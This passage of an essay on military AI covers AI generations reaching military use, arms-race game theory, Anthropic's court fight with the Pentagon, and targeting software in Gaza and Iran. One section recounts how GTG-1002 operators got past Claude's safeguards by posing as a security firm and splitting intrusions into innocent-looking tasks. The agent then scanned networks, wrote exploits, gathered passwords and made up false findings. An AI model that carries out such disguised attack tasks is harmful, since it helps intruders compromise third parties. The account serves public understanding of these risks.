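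The evidence from the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is better. The *Washington Post* reported that Maven, by then a much larger platform run by Palantir, had worked with Claude to suggest targets and rank them by importance. If that is right, an older AI technology, image recognition, picked out objects, and a newer one, a language model, helped turn them into a list of targets. The head of Central Command confirmed in March that his forces were using AI tools to sift data. He did not name a product, and said that people made the final decisions.

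Language models have very probably been used in attacks, but the details come from unnamed officials. Some of them may have had reasons to talk, because the Pentagon and Anthropic were then in a dispute over terms of use that soon reached the courts. Maven's role in 2024 is better supported, because a named official described it in connection with strikes on a known date.

### Agents and GTG-1002

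An agent is usually a language model that runs in a loop. It picks a step, carries it out with other software, reads the result and picks the next. This lets it work for hours on a task such as writing or hacking software.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment for keeping it private. That November it reported that a group had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the group, which it labelled GTG-1002, in mid-September and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

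According to Anthropic, the operators chose the targets and built a framework that split each intrusion into small tasks. They told Claude that it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences, so that each task looked innocent on its own. Claude then scanned the networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

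Security researchers quickly objected. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as addresses or file signatures, that would let other defenders check whether they had been attacked. It did not explain how it had measured the 80–90%. Most of the tools were well known and freely available. Claude also made things up, sometimes claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. Anthropic first announced that the agent had made thousands of requests per second, then had to correct this to thousands in total, often several per second. China's government denied involvement.

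There is also reason to suspect a commercial motive, since a company that sells AI for cyber defence gains from a story in which attackers already have it. But the story was also about Anthropic's own safeguards failing. The company held the logs and was admitting that its product had helped people break into other firms, so it is hard to believe that nothing happened. Its estimate of how little the humans did deserves more doubt, because it depends entirely on how one divides up the work. The estimate hardly matters to whether agents have reached attack use, since they have if people used one to break into even a few of these networks.

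### The five generations compared

The lags in this table run from a celebrated civilian result to the first recorded military or hostile use.

| Generation | Civilian breakthrough | First recorded use | Lag in years | Sense reached | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems and planning | XCON, 1980 | DART, winter 1990–91 | 10 | Military use | Strong for its use, weak for its value |
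| Image recognition | AlexNet, 2012 | Project Maven, December 2017 | 5 | Attack use (acknowledged 2024) | Strong: founding memo and a named official |
| Reinforcement learning | AlphaGo, 2016 | AlphaDogfight and U-2 tests, 2020 | 4 | Military use, in tests | Strong for the tests, none for combat |
| Language models | GPT-3, 2020 | GAMECHANGER, by early 2022 | 2 | Attack use (Iran, 2026) | Moderate: press reports, partly confirmed |
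| Agents | Claude Code, February 2025 | Extortion and espionage, mid-2025 | Under 1 | Attack use (cyber) | One company's account |

All five generations have reached military use and three have reached attack use, though the evidence of attack use is solid only for image recognition. None has reached mass-harm use. The killing in Gaza, where Israel used software to generate targets, comes closest in scale, but air forces destroyed cities long before they had AI, and Israel would have had the bombs without it.

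Laplace's rule, applied to five cases, gives the next generation a 6/7 chance of military use, a 4/7 chance of attack use and a 1/7 chance of mass-harm use. The 1/7 comes almost entirely from the rule's prior, since five cases are too few to rule out much. The 4/7 is also fragile, because a sceptic who accepts only image recognition as a proven case of attack use would get 2/7.

The answer also depends on which generations of AI are chosen, as it did with Meselson's technologies. A biologist's list of AI methods might begin with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has no known use in attacks. Models that forecast the weather, programs that prove theorems and systems that recommend films have no known use in attacks either. Drug-discovery models have proposed toxic molecules on a computer, but nobody is known to have made a weapon from one. Some of these methods may have secret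 uses, and air forces do need weather forecasts. Still, on the public record, people have not turned every generation of AI into a means of attack, though it is close to true that armies find some use for each one.

### Has the lag shrunk?

The lags in the table fall from ten years to five, four, two and less than one, but this apparent acceleration in AI's use as a weapon depends heavily on the starting dates. XCON and Claude Code were commercial products, while AlexNet was a research result and AlphaGo's victory was a public spectacle. Measuring each lag from an early research system to the same end date produces a very different pattern.

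| Generation | Early research system | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems and planning | DENDRAL, which identified chemical structures, 1965 | 25 |
| Image recognition | A network that read handwritten postcodes, 1989 | 28 |
| Reinforcement learning | TD-Gammon, which played backgammon, 1992 | 28 |
| Language models | The first widely cited neural language model, 2003 | 19 |
| Agents | "Softbots" that used the early internet, 1994 | 31 |

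With these dates, there is no trend. The problem is that they are as open to dispute as the others. Dating language models from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, for example, gives a negative lag, because GAMECHANGER was already in use.

The end dates are no more certain. In 1973, seven years before XCON, DARPA began paying for HASP, an expert system meant to find submarines from underwater sound. In January 1991, American Tomahawk missiles steered towards targets in Iraq partly by comparing a camera's view of the ground with a stored picture. This crude form of image recognition was used in combat 21 years before AlexNet. If only use in an attack counts, a lag can be calculated for just three generations, and two of those lags depend on the weaker evidence.

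A narrower and more plausible claim is that less time now passes between a product going on sale and somebody using it for harm. Maven's staff had to label their own images and build their own computers. The people behind GTG-1002 needed skill and a good framework, but they used a ready-made agent that a company was selling to programmers. The delay has probably shortened, though the two tables don't prove it.

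The idea of a lag between civilian invention and military use is doubtful for the earliest AI, because the military funded much of it. The US Navy funded the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in the 1950s. By the 1980s DARPA was the largest funder of computer science in the United States. This had reversed by 2017, when Allen observed that the best AI came from companies and universities that published much of their work and had little to do with the Pentagon. Maven's founders therefore spent their first months looking for partners in an industry that was wary of helping them.

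## Why do states and companies find it hard to refuse?

Two states can each have a good reason to build a weapon and both end up worse off than if neither had built it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how. Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons or hold back, without seeing the other's decision. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, and the same values apply to the other.

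| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Build | 4 | 2 |

If its rival holds back, a state that builds gains a military advantage and gets 4 points instead of 3. If its rival builds, a state that also builds avoids being outmatched and gets 2 instead of 1. Building is better by one point either way, so both states build and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. It can arise even when neither government is aggressive or confused, and exchanging promises does not help, because each government gains by breaking its own.

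A penalty for building can make restraint the better choice. If a state that builds expects to lose *p* points, perhaps through sanctions, building yields 4 − *p* or 2 − *p*, while holding back still yields 3 or 1. Once *p* exceeds 1, restraint is better whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If inspectors catch half of all violators, the penalty must exceed 2 points. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 10, far more than any outcome in the table is worth. An agreement with poor verification therefore needs threats so large that perhaps nobody would believe them.

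States also face the same choice year after year, so a state could hold back for as long as its rival does and build for good after the first violation. Cheating then brings 4 for one year and 2 in every later year, against a steady 3 for keeping the agreement. If a government values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, and so on for later years, keeping the agreement is at least as good when

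3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2.

Most governments probably care about next year at least half as much as this one. But that is enough only if the rival discovers the cheating within a year. If discovery takes five years, the cheat collects 4 in each of those years, and *d* must be at least 0.87. A leader who expects to leave office in four years may not be that patient.

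### When restraint pays if both choose it

In the first table, being the only armed state is the best outcome. That might not be true if the weapon is expensive or could start a war by mistake. The values could then look like this.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 2 |

Now the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. Joint restraint is stable, because a state that breaks it drops from 4 to 3. Joint building is stable too, because a state that stops alone drops from 2 to 0. This is an *assurance game*, and the outcome depends on trust. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* on average and building is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is at least as good when 4*q* ≥ 2 + *q*, or *q* ≥ 2/3.

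A state that sees a 60% chance of its rival holding back will therefore build, even though it would prefer that neither had the weapon. Better defences can lower the probability a state needs before it holds back too. If they raise the value of being the only unarmed state from 0 to 1, a probability of 1/2 is enough.

### Which game are states in?

A state that was certain its rival had held back would still build the weapon in the prisoner's dilemma, but would stop in the assurance game. Governments rarely have that certainty, but the United States came close to it during its wartime atomic bomb project. Many of the project's scientists had joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but it continued and supplied the bombs dropped on Japan. This is an imperfect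 test because the United States was still at war, but fear of a rival's bomb was clearly not the only motive.

The Soviet germ-weapons programme, which grew after the Americans gave up theirs, is harder to interpret. A state in a prisoner's dilemma would act that way, but so would a state in an assurance game if it believed its rival's renunciation was a hoax, as Soviet leaders did. To tell the two apart, historians need to know what leaders believed as well as what they did. Good evidence would include internal papers on how a government would respond if its rival stopped, an offer to accept intrusive inspections, or a programme that slowed when intelligence about the rival improved. Public statements are poor evidence, because a government in either game has reason to say it would stop if others did.

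Some states may be in neither game. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it might prefer a war in which both sides have autonomous drones to one in which neither does. A treaty banning such drones wouldn't benefit a state with that preference, no matter how good the inspections were.

The answer probably depends on how AI is used as well as on the state. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That looks like an assurance game, since neither seems to gain from being the only one to hand the decision to a machine. Drones that keep flying when jammed look more like a prisoner's dilemma. The mutual fear between Washington and Beijing that Kritski and Almeida describe fits either game.

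### The argument from rivals' advantage

Officials who oppose restraint usually reason as if they were in the first game. In 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, warned that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, though he added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then the American Air Force secretary, told the *New York Times* that opponents would not accept a ban on machines deciding to attack, and would gain "a huge advantage" if the United States imposed one on itself.

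The strongest version of the argument starts with the claim that a weapon that needs a person's approval will lose to one that does not, at least in fights that last seconds. On this view, a country cannot wait to see whether its rival builds such weapons, because software, factories and training take years, and it cannot inspect the rival's code. So if it holds back alone, the weapon will exist anyway, and its restraint affects only who has it. If the rival cares less about the laws of war, civilians may be worse off too.

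The economic historian Skidelsky (2025), in *Robots as Weapons of War*, states the premise more flatly than most of its supporters, though he deplores it. He says that no government will limit a technology if doing so gives an advantage to a potential enemy. He thinks AI is harder to limit than poison gas or nuclear weapons because inspectors could identify those, while AI enters almost every part of military work. In the first game, this lowers the chance of catching a cheat and so lowers the expected penalty.

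Governments do accept limits that they expect to benefit from. Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, partly out of self-interest, so "no government" is too strong. The officials' argument needs evidence that a particular AI weapon would give a real and lasting advantage, and they often leave this out. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, used the same reasoning in August 2026 against a proposed body that would test AI models before release. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said, in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He was not talking about weapons. If the argument works against any delay, it doesn't help in deciding which delays are worthwhile.

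Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, argued instead in a 2018 paper that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race is under way, because it makes cooperation look naive and may bring about the competition it describes. If a race follows, the competitors have reason to cut corners on safety, and the winner may gain too much power.

How far this is right depends on the game. In the assurance game, a politician who keeps saying that China will never hold back lowers other officials' estimate of *q*, and once it falls below 2/3 they will choose to build. In the prisoner's dilemma, talk doesn't change the choice, since building is better whatever anyone expects. At least one good historical example supports the claim. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By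 late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of missiles able to reach the United States. The Americans still deployed about 1,000 Minuteman missiles alone, and the Soviets spent the rest of the decade catching up.

But Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles, and the two countries would have been rivals whatever their politicians said, as the United States and China would be now. Careful language might prevent some of the race, but surely not all of it.

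### What happened to the companies' pledges

A company that turns down military work is playing a version of the first game against other companies. If only one refuses, another gets the contract, but if all of them refuse, the armed forces have to accept the companies' conditions or do the work themselves.

Google was the first large AI company to try refusing. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. After Google left, the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

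In February 2025 Google dropped the promise. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained in a blog post that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead.

Two other companies had already loosened their bans on military use. In January 2024 OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people. It cited cybersecurity work with DARPA as an example of what it wanted to allow. By the end of that year it had agreed to help Anduril, a weapons company, improve its defences against drones. Meta's licence for Llama, a family of language models that anyone can download, also banned military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. A few days earlier, Reuters had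 reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military intelligence. Meta called that use unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it. The ban had restrained only people willing to obey it, which is a small example of the argument from rivals' advantage.

Google attributes its change to rivalry between states, but rivalry between companies would explain it about as well. The Pentagon is a large customer, and by 2025 several of Google's competitors were selling to it. Under either explanation, Google's executives could have been sincere in 2018, because a pledge can become much harder to keep over seven years as the military finds more uses for a product.

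### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic kept two of its limits and went to court over the consequences. The best account of the facts, most of them undisputed, is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

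Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for the public. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Offensive cyber operations are a form of attack, so Anthropic was not refusing to let its model be used as a weapon. Its limit on autonomous weapons also did not cover software that proposes targets for a person to approve.

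Accounts differ on whether Anthropic allows the military to develop weapons with Claude. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development among the permitted uses. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that the terms forbid weapons development and "battlefield management applications", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin found that Anthropic had agreed during the negotiations to give up most of its restrictions, so Michael may have been referring to older or commercial terms.

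Those negotiations began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new internal platform and asked to use it "for all lawful uses". Amodei and Michael exchanged emails for three months. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to attack people without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so requiring uses to be "lawful" offered little protection. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

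The military operation that captured Nicolás Maduro that month made things worse. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, and Michael took the question as a sign that the company might object in the middle of a war. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had offered at a December meeting to consider exceptions to their limits if officials called them in real time. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but Michael saw it as a demand to approve operations.

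Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers and none would ever hold a veto over his department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that he "cannot in good conscience" agree.

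At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal papers followed on 3 March under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the first of them, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

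### Two courts, two answers

The two laws led to two cases. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. One law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would. The government's only justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but uncontradicted evidence from Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them in public, and added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

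The challenge under the other law went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April three of its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that they weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke of the "very real prospect of new red lines".

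On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. He counted training Claude to refuse some tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive, though he saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". He also held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, and that this was not punishment for speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

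The two rulings are compatible on what the laws mean, because the laws are worded differently, but they disagree about why officials acted. Lin relied on the timing, since Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years without complaint and the penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement. But Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before that statement, and had tied it to the contract term. Anthropic's supporters can answer that the dispute had already been in the newspapers for weeks by then. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is more awkward for the government, because officials had considered forcing Anthropic to supply its product only days before calling that product too dangerous to buy.

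The best argument for the Pentagon, whatever anyone's motives, is that a commander needs to know that a tool will work. Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, in a passage quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Claude had refused some government requests, including ones that involved threat assessments and intercepted messages about violence. The democratic argument is that elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they fight. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government's side, argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses once its product is essential to a mission (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, statement for the America First Policy Institute, 2026).

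But the fear of a sudden refusal does not fit the actual dispute well. For military users, the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms. Keeping the limits would not have made the model stop in mid-operation, because the contract did not affect what the model had learned to refuse. The government's better argument is that a company that objects to a use could train the next model to resist it. The military tests each new model before installing it, but those tests cannot cover every situation.

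The ruling could reach well beyond AI. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It claimed that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek (2026) reported for Law360 that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance. Courts usually refuse such requests. But in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant this one, because it has reversed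 three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision had become public by early December 2026, and the Pentagon's ban remained in force.

### The price of refusing

In the first game, a penalty for building makes restraint the better choice, but the American government penalized restraint. A company that loses only the contract when it refuses loses at most one customer. Few companies could afford to refuse if they also lost every customer that works for the military, as Hegseth first ordered. Lin's ruling removed that wider ban, but the remaining part bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

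Anthropic's refusal was expensive but not ruinous. The company told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September. Yet in November investors paid $81.3 billion for shares in the company's stock-market listing, a record according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company, or one that sold mainly to governments, would have found it much harder to refuse.

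The strength of Anthropic's product also helped. The Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had failed, and in April White House officials were discussing how the government might use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding weaknesses in software. But the two limits apply only to Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei, whose company had just lost the business, told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement were "safety theater". If he was right, the Pentagon got from OpenAI most of what Anthropic had refused, but if the safeguards were real, a supplier could still obtain some limits by asking for them differently.

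## Can military AI reduce harm in war?

Amodei objected to autonomous attacks on people partly because Claude was not reliable enough to carry them out. Some people think machines could become reliable enough to fight more lawfully than soldiers do. If they are right, a rule against using AI in weapons could lead to more civilian deaths.

### A soldier without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case that military AI could reduce harm in war in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He began with how badly people behave in war. In a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to unnecessarily hitting civilians or damaging their property.

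A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait for more information where a frightened soldier would shoot. It does not want revenge for a dead friend. Arkin also expected it to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress interpret new information as confirming what they already expect. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members who expected an attack reported that it was descending.

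Arkin proposed a safeguard called an *ethical governor*, a program that checks each attack before a robot fires. It first checks the attack against prohibitions taken from the laws of war, then checks that the robot's orders require it. It estimates the harm to civilians, looks for a weapon or firing position that would reduce it, and blocks the shot if the harm is still too great. Arkin thought that machines might one day do better than soldiers in narrow situations, and he supported a moratorium until they could.

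Part of this advantage comes from distance, which a remote pilot already has. An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 still killed ten civilians, after staff had followed the wrong man's car for hours. Arkin could answer that this was scenario fulfilment again, and that a machine might have avoided it. A machine could have done so only if its makers had not trained it on the same assumptions.

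A robot that felt no anger would feel no mercy either. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, recalls in *Army of None* (2018) that a girl of about five or six walked around his team's position in Afghanistan with some goats, scouting for the Taliban. He thinks the laws of war would have allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody suggested it. Programmers could forbid a robot to shoot children, but they would have to think of each such case in advance.

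### Speed, precision and deterrence

Missile defence is the easiest case to accept. A missile skimming the sea at the speed of sound may appear over the horizon about 25 km from a ship, which gives the crew little more than a minute. Warships have therefore carried guns that can detect and shoot at missiles automatically since around 1980. Banning these guns would endanger sailors and protect very few civilians. Automatic defences still carry risks. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, which also worked largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq and killed three airmen. A Pentagon review found that the crews had been taught to trust the software.

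Supporters also say that AI makes attacks more precise. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, the United States listed ways AI might spare civilians, such as munitions that disarm themselves and better estimates of what a strike will do. But better guidance doesn't correct a mistake about who is at the target, so a weapon can land exactly where its users aimed it and still kill the wrong people.

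Machines can also replace soldiers in dangerous work, which matters a great deal to a country like Ukraine. A common worry is that leaders who expect few losses will go to war more readily, but military AI might also prevent wars by deterring attackers. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, described a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones if China invaded, with the aim of deterring an invasion. Deterrence could save more lives than any improvement in targeting, but its effect is almost impossible to measure because nobody can know how many wars it prevented.

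### Three tests for a strike

The United States, Russia and some other military powers hold that existing humanitarian law is enough. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains the main tests a strike must pass under that law.

*Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a barracks that has become a school is no longer one. If attackers doubt whether a school is being used for military action, they must presume that it is civilian. Image recognition can misjudge whether a target is lawful because it goes by appearance, while the law often depends on what someone is doing. A fighter who is surrendering may look much like one who isn't. A hurried operator can also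 misjudge a target by accepting the label on the screen without checking it.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm that planners expect is excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building. Judging the value of destroying the building is much harder for software, since that depends on the whole campaign plan, and no formula defines "excessive". An operator short of time may simply apply a preset limit on civilian deaths. Both the software and the operator can also calculate correctly from wrong information. If planners wrongly believe a building is empty, a strike on it will always look proportionate.

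*Precaution* requires planners to do everything feasible to verify a target and to take constant care to spare civilians. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A program fails this test if nobody designed it to check how old its information is, and an operator fails by assuming that it has checked. AI could also help more with this test than with the others. If software can compare every target with recent satellite pictures in seconds, that check becomes feasible, and an army has less excuse for skipping it.

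So the American position is right that the law already covers these weapons, but the law doesn't settle how much testing a program needs or how long a person must spend reviewing its advice. The three tests now depend on those details.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Robert Sparrow's objection would apply even to a machine that made few mistakes. In his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, he argued that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can fairly be held responsible for the civilians who die in it. Suppose an autonomous weapon that learns from experience attacks people who are surrendering. The programmers could not have predicted the attack and may have warned that one was possible. The commander did not choose those targets. Blaming the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow concluded that this *responsibility gap* makes it wrong to use such weapons.

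The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable weapon. An officer who fires artillery near a village knows that some shells fall short and has to answer for taking that risk. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller added in 2016 that we accept a similar arrangement for bridges and medicines. Regulators set a tolerable failure rate, and makers have to meet it. If they do, a death may be nobody's fault without making the practice wrong. This is a good answer, but it requires someone to know the failure rate, and the villagers have not agreed to the risk as bridge users arguably have.

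Sparrow himself doesn't find every autonomous weapon troubling. He told Jacobin that it is hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tank from a tractor. He was also cautious about a Russian drone that reportedly killed three Ukrainian civilians in the summer of 2026. The drone was designed to recognise propane tanks, but people had chosen that kind of target and pointed the drone towards a particular petrol station, so it isn't hard to say who should answer for those deaths. Assigning responsibility becomes harder only as people leave more of the choice to the machine.

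Others object to letting a machine make the decision to kill at all. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a person should weigh each decision to take a life, because a machine cannot understand what it means to end one. Critics answer that a gunner shelling a map reference doesn't weigh individual lives either, and that most civilians would rather be safe than have a human make the decision to kill them. The second point seems decisive if the machine is safer. If it isn't, or if nobody knows, Heyns's rule at least keeps a person in place who can refuse to kill.

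### Lavender and the Gospel

That safeguard depends on how carefully the person considers each decision. The most detailed claims about this come from the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which investigated software that the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas attacks of October 2023. One program, The Gospel, marks buildings, and another, Lavender, marks people, according to Common Dreams. The Gospel reportedly generated targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation, and a third program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when people on Lavender's list had gone home, often to their families.

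Six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, according to the investigation that Progressive Hub reposted. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. Fortune (2024) reported that at one point it marked as many as 37,000 people. Its data had also included some civil defence workers. One officer said that he and his colleagues were often a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, according to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

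The officers knew that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. Ynet reports that the intelligence unit based its 90% accuracy figure on a random sample. The figure must mean that about nine in ten of the people Lavender marked were militants, because a 10% error rate across all 2.2 million or so Gazans would produce some 220,000 errors, far more than everyone on the list and every Hamas fighter combined. A list of 37,000 would therefore include about 3,700 people who were not militants. This isn't an estimate of deaths, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list. The true number of unlawful targets could be higher, because the unit judged the sample by its own idea of a militant, and a Hamas member with no part in the fighting is not normally a lawful target.

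Israel's military disputes most of this. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and flatly denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). It also said it does not use AI to identify "terrorist operatives" or to predict whether someone is one. Its spokesman said analysts must examine each target independently. UPI (2024) found his distinction between a database and a list of targets unclear, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas member, which would make a database of members a list of possible targets.

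The six officers were anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their account. But the denial is hard to reconcile with a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, which the Guardian later reported. In it, an AI specialist from Israel's signals intelligence unit described software that started with known members of a group, ranked other people by how closely they resembled those members and applied a cut-off. He said that people made the final decisions. So software like that described by the officers very probably existed. The evidence for how quickly people approved its suggestions comes from the officers themselves.

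If their account is right, it counts against Arkin's argument, though one detail partly supports him. An officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier". But commanders had set the rules in advance, and two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A program with no desire for revenge does not help much if the people who set its limits are angry, and it lets them act on a scale that would have exhausted human analysts. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year and that one AI system had produced 100 a day.

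### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Iranian state media put the toll at 168. Just Security reports that after the first missile, the head teacher moved children to a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and that the second missile hit that room.

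The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as military. The base next door was a lawful target, but a wall separated the school from it by about 2017. A commercial satellite picture from 2018 shows the school's bright walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the planners reportedly used satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school, although commercial pictures of about that age do show it.

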